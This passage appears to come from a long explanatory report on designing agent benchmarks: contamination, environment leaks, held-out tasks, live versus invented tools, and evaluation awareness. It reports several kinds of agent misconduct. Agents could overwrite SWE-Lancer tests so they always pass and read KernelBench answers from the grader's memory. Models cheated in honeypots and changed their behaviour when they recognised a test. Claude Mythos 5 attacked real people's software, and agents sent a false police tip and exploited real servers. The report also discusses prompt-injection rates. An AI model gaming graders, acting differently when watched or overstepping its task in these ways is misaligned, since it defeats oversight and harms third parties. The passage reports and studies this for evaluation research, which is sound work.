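| Route | Offline | Invented | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training contamination | No effect | Old sources can't supply the values, but a published task can | No direct effect; variants can reveal it |
| Search-time contamination | Prevents it if no connection remains | Nothing to find until someone publishes the task | No effect |
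| Environment leak | No effect | No effect; an invented record can contain the answer | No effect; the leak is there on every run |

### Benchmarks that need no web access and still lack protection

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten widely used benchmarks with a list of good practices that they call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has separate items for reliance on outside services, for the agent's access to the answers, and for measures against contamination, such as a private test set. Eight of the ten benchmarks needed no external API, and five of those eight had no measures against contamination:

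| Benchmark | Tasks | Measures against contamination | Answers out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | None | Yes |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | None | Yes |
| τ-bench | Customer service | None | Yes |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | None | Yes |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | None | No |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | Private test set | No |
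| BIRD | Writing database queries | Private test set | Yes |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | Experiments to measure contamination and plagiarism | Yes |

"None" means that Zhu and colleagues found no such measures in the benchmark's paper or code. It doesn't show that any model had memorized the tasks. Only MLE-bench's makers had announced plans to keep adding new tasks.

KernelBench shows how an answer can leak without a network or even a readable file. Its grader ran the reference solution and then the agent's code in the same process, so the agent's code could read the correct results from memory that the grader had not cleared.

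SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. An agent without the password could still list and overwrite the files. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. This is grader gaming, not contamination, but both problems arise when the agent can reach the grading files.

A benchmark that appears self-contained can still drift as websites change. OSWorld needs no external API, but some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. Changes to those websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

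ToolMisuseBench is offline, synthetic and deterministic, but its test tasks are public, including the conditions for success. Sigdel and Baral published them so that other researchers could check every result. However, a developer who downloads the dataset from Hugging Face as training text also gets the complete grading criteria.

### Fresh values

The simplest repair is to replace fixed values with random ones. DreamBench-SWE does this for facts that the agent has to remember. Each task has three sessions. In one of the first two, the agent might learn a reviewer's rule that all exports from one module must contain a certain marker. In the last session, the agent must write code that passes only if it reproduces the marker exactly, and the prompt doesn't state the marker.

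A language model drafts each new task with placeholders for the secret values. A program then generates the values with a cryptographic random source and inserts them into the earlier session, the hidden test and the reference solution. Singh rejects any task in which a person or a language model made up the secret. This is sensible because a string that one model invents to look random may be fairly easy for a similar model to guess.

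A properly random value is practically impossible to guess if it is long enough. A 128-bit token, which fits in 32 hexadecimal digits, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance of guessing it in one try is

1/2¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹

and a trillion different guesses would raise that only to about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

If the grader instead checks a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether Ana is owed a refund, an agent that guesses at random is right half the time. If it gets four independent tries and passes when any of them is right, it passes 94% of the time (1 − (1/2)⁴). Also, if three quarters of the complaints in the test are justified, an agent that always says yes scores 75% without opening the database. Requiring ten independent yes-or-no answers to be right would reduce the chance of passing by random guessing to 1 in 1,024.

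Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket, and the grader only checks that the database is unchanged.

DreamBench-SWE has both kinds of task. An agent without any memory of earlier sessions passed 21 of 180 runs. Eighteen of those passes came from tasks in which the right response is to ignore a false lesson or an irrelevant fact. The agent passed every run of these tasks because it had nothing to ignore, so Singh doesn't count them as valid evidence about memory. The agent passed only 3 of the other 162 runs. In the same experiment, agents with one of three memory systems passed between 82 and 97 of the 180 runs. Success in the remaining tasks evidently did depend on the hidden facts, since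 the agent without memory almost always failed them.

Long random values also make leaks easier to recognize. Singh scanned the runs for hidden answers and got some false alarms from strings such as "arity=2" and "1-based", which also occurred in material the agents were allowed to see. A 32-digit random string would not appear in that material by coincidence, so a match would indicate a leak.

The protection lasts only as long as the values stay out of training data. Singh points out that a model could know these values if it had trained on the benchmark's records, which are included in the public release. Testers can avoid this by drawing new values for each round. Saving the seed keeps the runs repeatable, but testers need to keep it private until the tests are over.

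### Held-out tasks and late grading files

A held-out set goes further by keeping whole tasks from developers and the public. BIRD and SWE-Lancer both have one. But outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits of public coding benchmarks found many. Cai and colleagues object to CursorBench because outsiders can't see whether its selection of tasks favors its maker's own agent.

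WorkBuddy Bench is fully public, including its tests and reference solutions. Its team plans to replace tasks as exposure grows, and allows for canary strings. The team acknowledges that a score becomes weaker evidence the longer a version of the benchmark has been public.

During a run, however, WorkBuddy Bench's container holds only the agent's workspace. The benchmark adds the tests after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read or overwrite them. This would have prevented the SWE-Lancer problem. For KernelBench, the equivalent would be to run the reference solution in a separate process.

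Inserting the grading files late protects only those files. The agent can still find an answer that is already in the workspace, for example in the note on charge 7731 or in a repository's later history.

### New values with familiar steps

Suppose the shop's testers generate a thousand practice tasks from Ana's complaint, each with a new customer, amount and charge number. A developer trains an agent on them, and it learns to find the order, list the charges and refund the later one. The testers then generate another hundred tasks with unseen values, and the agent solves them all.

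The agent may have learned only that sequence of calls. If a customer ordered two identical lamps and paid for each separately, it might refund the second payment without checking whether it was a mistake. Under the narrower definition of contamination, this is only practice, but the agent's perfect score on the new values doesn't show that it can handle billing complaints.

The testers can introduce novelty at three levels:

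- **Values:** the same complaint with new names, amounts and charge numbers.
- **Task templates:** a different complaint, such as two legitimate payments that look like a duplicate.
- **Domains:** a different kind of service, such as hotel bookings, with its own tools and rules.

An agent can't rely on a memorized answer when a task has new values, or on a memorized sequence of calls when the task has a new template. Only a new domain tests whether the agent can learn to use unfamiliar tools in general.

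The tasks in ToolMisuseBench differ much more in their values than in their templates. The same family of generators produced the training, development and test sets. Across the 5,000 training tasks, only 56% of the instructions and 75% of the starting states are unique. An agent trained on these tasks will probably have practiced most of the patterns in the test, even if it never sees a test task.

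DreamBench-SWE limits this kind of repetition by allowing no more than four tasks to share a skeleton, which includes the pattern of events, the type of task and the way the test checks it. Changing a token or swapping a noun doesn't count as a new skeleton. Some of WorkBuddy Bench's security tasks have a narrower safeguard. Testers rename an input file to see whether the agent's program reads the file's structure or only recognizes its name.

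Kapoor and colleagues turn this into a general rule: the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers have seen. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school math problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
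| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that gets redesigned | Examples that differ from the known ones | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for intending to create a suitable held-out set. Another 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark's makers had in mind, so the counts in individual rows are uncertain.

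By this standard, new names and charge numbers are enough only for the first row. A benchmark that claims to measure customer service as a whole needs complaints that its developers haven't practiced.

The web benchmark WebArena shows that developers can tailor an agent to a benchmark even without live websites. Its 812 tasks use copies of six websites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. When Kapoor and colleagues examined it, an agent called STeP led the ranking with 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to open a Reddit user's profile, the agent adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address.

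That procedure works for any user but would fail on a site with a different address scheme, so a test with new names would not reveal the weakness. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do far worse on unfamiliar websites, though they didn't test this. They also stress that its developers had the legitimate goal of combining prepared procedures for tasks known in advance. The score is misleading only if it is taken as a measure of how well the agent browses the web in general.

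### Isolation has to be checked

An evaluator who declares a test isolated may be wrong. Singh had to discard the first set of DreamBench-SWE results after an audit found that the agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions.

For the new runs, Singh put each agent in a container without those files and made the program record a failure, rather than continue without protection, if the container was unavailable. Three tests then confirmed that the agents could not see the benchmark's folders or a file planted as bait. This is good evidence that the files were out of reach locally, but the network remained open, and the tests do not rule out access that way.

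Inspecting a benchmark's paper and code can also miss leaks. Zhu and colleagues concluded that agents could not reach the answers in Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI found environment leaks in both from its own transcripts. The two groups may have used different versions or settings, which is another reason for evaluators to check the setup they actually run.

Even a direct check can miss a problem. Singh admitted a new task to DreamBench-SWE only after an agent without memory failed it in a trial. The six tasks about ignoring false or irrelevant information passed this check, but the agent without memory solved all six on every run of the full experiment.

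Claims about training data deserve the same caution. Cai and colleagues say in one passage that they built their tasks from content excluded from models' training data before the release. That is hard to reconcile with 34 coding tasks based on public changes to well-known projects, and with their warning that models may have seen those changes.

Most of the necessary checks take little work. From inside the container, testers can try to open an outside web page and to read a planted file. They can run an agent that does nothing and see how many tasks it passes. They can also give the model Ana's complaint without any tools and ask which charge to refund. If it answers 7731, it got that number from somewhere other than the database.

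## What invented tools measure and what they leave out

A test without leaks can still mislead. The shop's billing test contains no website, for example, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can handle refunds on a real payment site.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. GPQA would be a poor test of web search, for example, because Scale AI's agents scored about as well on it without searching. External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere, such as with other tools or in real use. A test can have construct validity without external validity. The shop's test may be a sound measure of how an agent handles billing complaints with three tools, but the same agent may still struggle when a real company gives it fifty.

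### One train journey in three environments

Take a simple request: "Book me the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London on Tuesday that arrives before 11:00."

To buy a train ticket on a live site, the agent has to find a seller, dismiss the cookie notice, log in, enter the journey, compare the fares and pay. Fares change between runs, so the grader has to work out the right train at the time of each run, and the agent buys a real ticket every time it succeeds. The site may also block automated visitors, so the agent can fail without making a mistake.

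A saved copy of the site keeps the fares fixed, and the agent still has to read a crowded page. But saved pages can't process a booking, so the testers must either program that step themselves or leave it out. If they leave it out, they can test only whether the agent finds the train.

In the abstract version, `find_trains(origin, destination, date)` returns a short list, and `book_seat(train, passenger)` books from it:

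| Train | Departs | Arrives | Changes | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:05 | 09:20 | 0 | £72 |
| 2 | 07:30 | 10:40 | 1 | £31 |
| 3 | 08:10 | 10:25 | 0 | £54 |
| 4 | 09:15 | 11:30 | 0 | £38 |

Train 3 is correct. An agent that overlooks the arrival time will book train 4, and one that overlooks the word "direct" will book train 2. Booking train 1 suggests that the agent ignored the price. In a real timetable, each wrong train seldom corresponds to a single mistake, so a wrong booking on the live site is harder to explain.

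The abstract version isolates these skills:

- **Choosing tools:** searching before booking.
- **Filling in arguments:** entering Leeds as the origin and Tuesday's date.
- **Tracking state:** not booking a second seat after the first booking has gone through.
- **Obeying rules:** asking the passenger first if the testers require approval for fares over £50.
- **Recovering from planned errors:** searching again when the first booking attempt returns "seat no longer available".

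It drops everything that comes from dealing with a real website:

- **Finding sources:** learning which sites sell the ticket.
- **Judging reliability:** deciding whether a reseller's "from £19" offer is genuine.
- **Logins:** signing in, or noticing that the session has expired.
- **Page layouts:** finding the small print that says a train involves a change.
- **Long or malformed replies:** picking four trains out of a page full of advertisements, or out of half a page.
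- **Unexpected change:** coping with a strike or a redesigned booking form.

A frozen copy of a website keeps the layouts and long pages but usually not the logins. Testers can add back some of the difficulties that an abstract tool leaves out, for instance by having `find_trains` return two contradictory timetables, but they can't add surprises that none of them thought of.

An agent can score higher on the abstract test and still be worse at booking trains on the live site. Suppose an agent gets through the website to the right information with probability *n*, and then decides correctly with probability *d*. Its success rate on the live site is *n* × *d*, but the abstract test measures roughly *d*. If agent A has *d* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.5, it succeeds on the live site 47.5% of the time. Agent B, with *d* = 0.85 and *n* = 0.8, succeeds 68% of the time despite its lower score on the abstract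 test.

In the model, an agent decides as well on a website as it does with a clean table. That is optimistic, because the arrival time can be hard to find on a long page. But the live test is not necessarily more valid. A's 47.5% on that test is a misleading measure of how well it follows instructions, because nearly all its failures happen before it sees a timetable.

### Familiar names and meaningless names

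An agent can guess what `book_seat(train, passenger)` does before it reads the documentation, because its training data contained many similar functions. Testers can remove this help by renaming the tools `f1` and `f2` and the arguments `a`, `b` and `c`. The agent then depends entirely on the documentation. If that is missing too, the agent can't know whether a train search named `f1` expects the departure city or the destination first.

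The renaming defeats the purpose of a test of ordinary tool use, where knowing such things is part of the job. It makes more sense in a test of whether agents can learn an unfamiliar interface, but a real railway booking function would have a descriptive name, not `f2`. An agent may fail because it mixes up `f1` and `f2`, and the score would then understate its ability to learn a real interface.

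Plausible new names are a compromise between real names and meaningless ones. When Chen and colleagues disguised code by giving its files and functions such names, agents did no worse on problems newer than the models. Renaming therefore doesn't have to make a task harder, at least in programming, though this result doesn't extend to meaningless names.

Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent. Suppose a tool called `cancel_booking` only sends a cancellation request for staff to approve later. An agent that relies on the name will tell the passenger the ticket is cancelled. Real services also have misleading names like this, so this is a fair test of whether the agent reads the documentation.

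Testers can measure the effect of tool names by running the same tasks with ordinary names and with meaningless ones, keeping the documentation and the tools' behavior identical. If an agent solves 90% of the tasks with ordinary names and 60% with meaningless ones, the ordinary names raise its score by 30 percentage points. A third run with new but sensible names, such as `reserve_place`, would help show whether the agent lost useful knowledge or was confused by the meaningless labels.

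### One agent program for seven benchmarks

The train example assumes that the agent's program works equally well everywhere. *UniACE* tested how much that program matters. It covers seven benchmarks in 24 domains, from database queries to customer service. The full set of experiments used 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. Each benchmark keeps its own tasks and rules for success, but every model runs in the same agent program. Each task gets its own sandbox, a closed-off copy of its environment.

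Many scores changed enormously compared with the ones the benchmarks had reported:

| Benchmark | Model | Reported score | Score with shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 85.1% |
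| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

On the database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo probably gained because the original program required the model to write its actions as text in a set format and often couldn't parse them. The shared program uses structured tool calls, which avoid most of these failures. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o wrote longer replies that delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format.

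GPT-3.5-Turbo is unlikely to be 27 points better at customer service than its successor. A shared program gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions suit some models better than others. The reported scores are also older, so part of the change may come from other differences, such as an updated version of a model.

Some of the new scores are hard to interpret. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 10.8% to 38.0% on τ-bench's airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can also score 38% on them by doing nothing. The match may be a coincidence, but a score of 38% on that test is not evidence of skill.

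*UniACE* also used a language model to sort the failures by cause. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common cause was a reply that the program couldn't parse (37.8%), followed by faulty reasoning (31.8%). A train-booking test with failures like these would partly measure how well the model formats its replies.

A model's success with one set of simulated tools is a poor predictor of its success with another. Gemini-3-Flash scored 83.1% on a test of single function calls and 35.1% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which require an agent to deal with a customer over many steps. GPT-5-mini scored 54.8% and 79.9% on the same two tests. "Tool use" evidently covers several abilities, so a tool-use benchmark needs to specify which of them it tests.

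#### Live pages and saved pages

For two benchmarks that depend on web search, *UniACE* ran the same models in the same program with live pages and with saved ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Reported score | Live pages | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL, web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
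| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were higher with saved pages. According to the logs, this was partly because live pages had disappeared, sites had returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertisements and menus had used up the space available for reading. Qwen3 read about 127,000 tokens per task with live pages and 17,000 with saved ones.

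The frozen and abstract versions of the train task leave out these difficulties, but the table doesn't isolate their effect. The saved pages came from the benchmarks' own reference sources, and people had checked them, so an agent using them was searching a small collection known to contain the evidence. *UniACE* warns against treating the gaps as the effect of an unstable web.

The table also shows that no simple correction can account for the missing difficulties. Saved pages reduced Gemini's lead over Qwen3 on BFCL from 46.5 points to 19.5, but increased GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama on MultiAgentBench from 4.3 points to 35. An evaluator with only the saved-page scores could not have worked out either live gap.

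### Realism and unsafe behavior

Agents that behave safely in simple test environments may behave badly in realistic ones. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They classed 34 as sandboxed, four as containerized (with real software) and one as live. In the remaining benchmark, a language model simulates the tools.

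One paper concludes that more realistic environments consistently produce higher rates of unsafe behavior. Its main example compares two benchmarks. In OpenAgentSafety, agents use a real command line, browser and messaging software, and they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them the opportunity. In ToolEmu, where GPT-4 simulates the tools, the figure was 23.9%.

The two benchmarks differ in tasks, tools, models and scoring as well as realism. The 23.9% is the result for the safest agent in ToolEmu, so the closest equivalent in OpenAgentSafety is the 50% at the bottom of its range, which is still about twice as high. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu's method identified. If that share holds for the safest agent too, the gap would be larger. But nobody ran the same tasks in both environments, so the gap could come from the tasks alone.

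Other benchmarks in the same survey don't fit the pattern. Agent-SafetyBench is sandboxed, and the average agent behaved safely in only 30.4% of its cases. The unsafe rate of about 70% is well within OpenAgentSafety's range. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, is containerized, yet the rule-breaking rates for twelve recent models range from 12% to 67%.

Li and colleagues also ran those twelve models on two tests of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in an email or a web page. On AgentDojo, which they class as containerized, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time. On the sandboxed InjecAgent, ten of the twelve models resisted every attack. This gap is weaker evidence for the role of realism than it seems, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to every attack on AgentDojo and to none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues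 attribute the AgentDojo result to very capable agents following all instructions, including the injected ones, but in that case the same models should have done badly on InjecAgent too. Different attacks or a scoring error could explain the contradiction as well as realism does.

The study raises a broader doubt about construct validity, or whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to. Four safety benchmarks ranked the models in essentially unrelated orders, with an agreement of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A model that is "safe" on one may be among the worst on another. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the figure covers only the eleven models with complete results, and InjecAgent barely separates them. Ten gave in to none of its attacks, and the eleventh, Grok 4.20, gave in to one in 50.

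*UniACE* provides a better-controlled comparison. It ran two models on Agent-SafetyBench with the original tasks and scoring but a different agent program. Llama-3.1-70B's safety score fell by about 10 points, to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by about 14, to 22.9%. The models had apparently scored higher with the original program because it failed to read some of their tool calls, including harmful ones, that the new program carried out.

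Through this mechanism, realism could shift the result in either direction. An agent that can't get past a login page will do no damage behind it, so it may look safer on a live site than with an abstract tool that it can call in one step. Small design choices can also change the result greatly. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of an agent's own goals, in which removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. To isolate the effect of realism, evaluators would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with the same scoring and change only the environment.

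### Models that recognize a test

A timetable with one right train and three wrong ones, each wrong for a different reason, looks like something a tester would make up. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with a real passenger. This matters most when a test is meant to show whether a model behaves well unobserved.

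Some models write in their reasoning that they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organizations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Filtering such remarks out of the training data may not help. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes a small training run in which the model's awareness of being tested rose even though the team had removed every example that mentioned being tested.

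Other models don't mention it, so Anthropic also looks for signs in the model's internal activity. Its newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The figures in the Mythos 5.2 system card come from automated audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. The shares of transcripts that scored at least 6, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, are:

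| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures count transcripts and don't measure how much the behavior changed. A model that added a cautious sentence and a model that abandoned a harmful plan could both score 6. The figures also don't show whether the behavior got better or worse, and a model that believes nothing is real might take more risks. cheema criticizes the system card for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of the change. The 43% applies to Anthropic's audits, so the rate in a train-booking test could be far higher or lower.

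In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have flaws, so it may have become better at recognizing traps without becoming much more honest.

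*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long task, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

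The two findings can be reconciled if a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than whether it recognizes that it is in a test. The line in peralice's experiment both announced a test and described it as measuring behavior, which comes close to stating its purpose. But the studies used different models and tasks, and the real decisions in OpenAI's comparison may have been easier.

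Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested directly by altering its internal activity, a method called steering. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with three open models. The models carried out more harmful hypothetical tasks when they were made more aware of a test. On tasks with real data the effect varied, and making Qwen3 less aware doubled its rate of harmful actions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

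Researchers find it hard to check whether steering produces the behavior a model would show in use, because nobody knows what that behavior is. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to have a known difference. The model adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it believes it is being evaluated. Steering made it write code without type hints, as it would in normal use. This is encouraging, but a deliberately trained habit may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself.

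Models can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning says that nothing is real.

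### Narrow tests and narrow claims

Defenders of invented tools can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a narrow test is valid if the claim based on it is equally narrow. For example, a test of whether an agent follows a passenger's conditions can be valid without a login page.

Suppose an agent takes the abstract train test with 100 tasks, each with new stations, times and fares, and books the right train in 92 of them. This claim is justified:

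> Given two documented tools and a short, accurate timetable, the agent booked the train that met the passenger's conditions in 92 of 100 tasks.

If the tasks are a random sample from the testers' generator, the agent's success rate on further tasks of the same kind is probably between 85% and 96%. This claim is not justified:

> The agent can book train tickets online 92% of the time.

The second claim assumes that the agent would get through every website without trouble and would decide as well there as it does with four clean records. The test provides no evidence for either assumption.

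The weakness of this reply is that readers remember a benchmark's name and score but forget the test conditions. Readers who see a leaderboard headed "train booking" are likely to infer the broader claim even if the documentation makes only the narrow one. The narrow claim also has to be right about the cause of the failures. If six of the eight wrong bookings came from replies that the agent program couldn't parse, the test underestimates how well the model follows conditions.

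Failures on an abstract test are often more informative than successes. If an agent is asked for a direct train and books one with a change that the table plainly lists, it will probably make the same mistake on a crowded web page. An agent that books correctly from the table may still fail on the page. This is true only if the abstract version is easier, so it doesn't apply to a test made harder by calling its booking tool `f2`.

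## Choosing between live, frozen and invented environments

An evaluator who picks an environment makes four separate choices: whose data the tools return, whose interface the agent has to use, whether the world changes, and what the network lets the agent reach. Here are five ways to combine them for the train journey from Leeds to London:

| Environment | Data | Interface | Changes in the world | Agent's network access |
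|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live booking site | Real fares | Real | At any time | Open |
| Saved pages | Real fares from one day | Real, but without booking | None | None |
| Replica of a railway's booking API | Invented fares | Real | Only those the testers planned or the agent causes | None |
| Simple search function connected to a live timetable | Real fares | Invented | At any time | One server |
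| `find_trains` and `book_seat` | Invented fares | Invented | Only those the testers planned or the agent causes | None |

The replica is somewhat more realistic, and the testers keep the same control. The agent has to handle the railway's many fields and obscure error codes, but the testers still know which train is right. The simple function with live fares is a poor combination for most purposes, because the agent never sees a real website and the fares still change between runs.

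Testers can also script changes to the environment. For example, they can cancel the same train after the agent's second tool call in every run, which tests whether agents adapt while giving them all the same conditions. Testers have to give up control for realism only when a test needs unplanned changes or facts that the agent must find on the real web.

### How live services fail

ToolBench is the classic example of a benchmark whose tools stopped working. The 2023 benchmark relied on 16,464 live APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. In a later scan reported in StableToolBench, only 44.4% of the APIs replied successfully. StableToolBench therefore used stored replies and generated missing ones with a language model, which removed much of the drift but introduced errors from the simulated replies.

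Newer benchmarks still have this problem. Website changes broke more than a quarter of OSWorld's Chrome tasks, and *UniACE*'s logs from 2026 record live pages that had disappeared or came back empty. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) points out that Toolathlon, a recent benchmark of tasks that involve several services, also depends on live services.

Even a fairly reliable service causes trouble in a long task. Suppose each call fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, and a task needs 20 calls. The share of runs that meet no failure is

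0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a run makes 20 tool calls, each call has a 2% chance of failing, and one failure ruins the run, a perfect agent scores about 67%. If the agent may retry a failed call once, both attempts fail only 0.04% of the time, and the agent scores about 99% (0.9996²⁰). Allowing one retry therefore raises the score by 32 points, which is more than the gap between most models. In a real outage the second attempt would probably fail too, so retries help less than this calculation suggests.

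Failures also penalize careful agents. An agent that finishes the task in 10 calls has no failed calls in 82% of runs, compared with 67% for one that makes another 10 calls to check its work.

Running the tools offline doesn't remove every such failure, because the model is often a remote service. Yang and colleagues audited the code of AppWorld, whose simulated apps run offline, and found that failures at the model's provider can use up an agent's allowed steps. The benchmark then scores the attempt as usual. Of the eleven other benchmarks in their main comparison, only two got even partial credit for separating such interruptions from the agent's own failures.

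Evaluators who need live services can alternate between agents, so that an outage doesn't affect only one of them. They can also run a scripted solution, with no model involved, before and after each batch. If the script fails, the service has probably changed. Deleting every run with a service error is riskier, because an agent that floods a service with requests may have caused the error itself.

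Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has identified minimal. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police during a test. Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Testers can't take back a tip that the police have already read, whereas they can undo a mistaken refund by resetting a database.

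### Answers that the grader looks up

Some live benchmarks include questions whose correct answers change over time. MCP-Universe, which Salesforce released in 2025, connects agents to real services through MCP, and its grader fetches the current answers to such questions during the test.

Suppose an agent has to find out how many open issues a GitHub project has. A stored answer of 412 might be wrong by the evening. A grader that queries GitHub accepts whatever number is correct at the time, so a model that has memorized "412" fails once the count changes. Fetching the answer at grading time therefore protects against both outdated answer keys and one kind of training contamination.

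Other upstream changes still cause errors:

- Somebody opens an issue between the agent's call and the grader's. The agent correctly answers 412, and the grader expects 413.
- GitHub renames the field that contains the count. The agent reads the new reply and understands it, but the grader's code breaks.
- GitHub returns a wrong number to both, and the grader accepts it.

Testers can catch the first of these by fetching the answer just before and just after each run and repeating the run if the two differ. A change in difficulty is harder to correct. Finding the cheapest direct train is easier on a day with two trains than on a day with twelve, even if the grader knows the right answer on both days. If the difficulty changes between March and June, agents tested in those months take different tests with the same wording.

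### What a live test can measure

Despite these drawbacks, a live test is the most direct way to measure how well an agent searches the web. To find out whether a recalled toy is still on sale, for example, an agent may need to find sources nobody selected for it, notice that a shop's page is out of date, and try another route when a site blocks it. A saved collection tests much less of these skills, because someone has already decided which pages belong in it.

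Live tests can also reveal behavior that testers didn't think to look for. An offline copy of the police form would have shown the same misbehavior without bothering anyone, but only if the testers had thought to include one.

Contamination is an equally strong reason to use a live test. A live test can use questions about events after the model's training data ends, as LiveBrowseComp does with facts from the preceding 90 days. Invented records are also new to the model, but the agent only has to find them in a small database, whereas it has to search for a recent fact among all the other pages on the web.

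### New questions from recent facts

People wrote the questions for LiveBrowseComp. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, automated the work and produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Their system runs on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and works as follows:

1. **Find starting points.** The model searches for people, organizations, products and events that were recently in the news. It collected about 50,000 of them in 50 subject areas.
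2. **Write a question.** From one starting point, an agent searches the live web and collects facts, including some from after January 1, 2026. It combines them into a question and replaces names and dates with vague descriptions. Older facts may appear in the question, but the answer has to rest on a new one.
3. **Filter the facts.** A second agent checks the new facts against other sources and discards older facts that are too well known. If fewer than five facts remain, the search continues.
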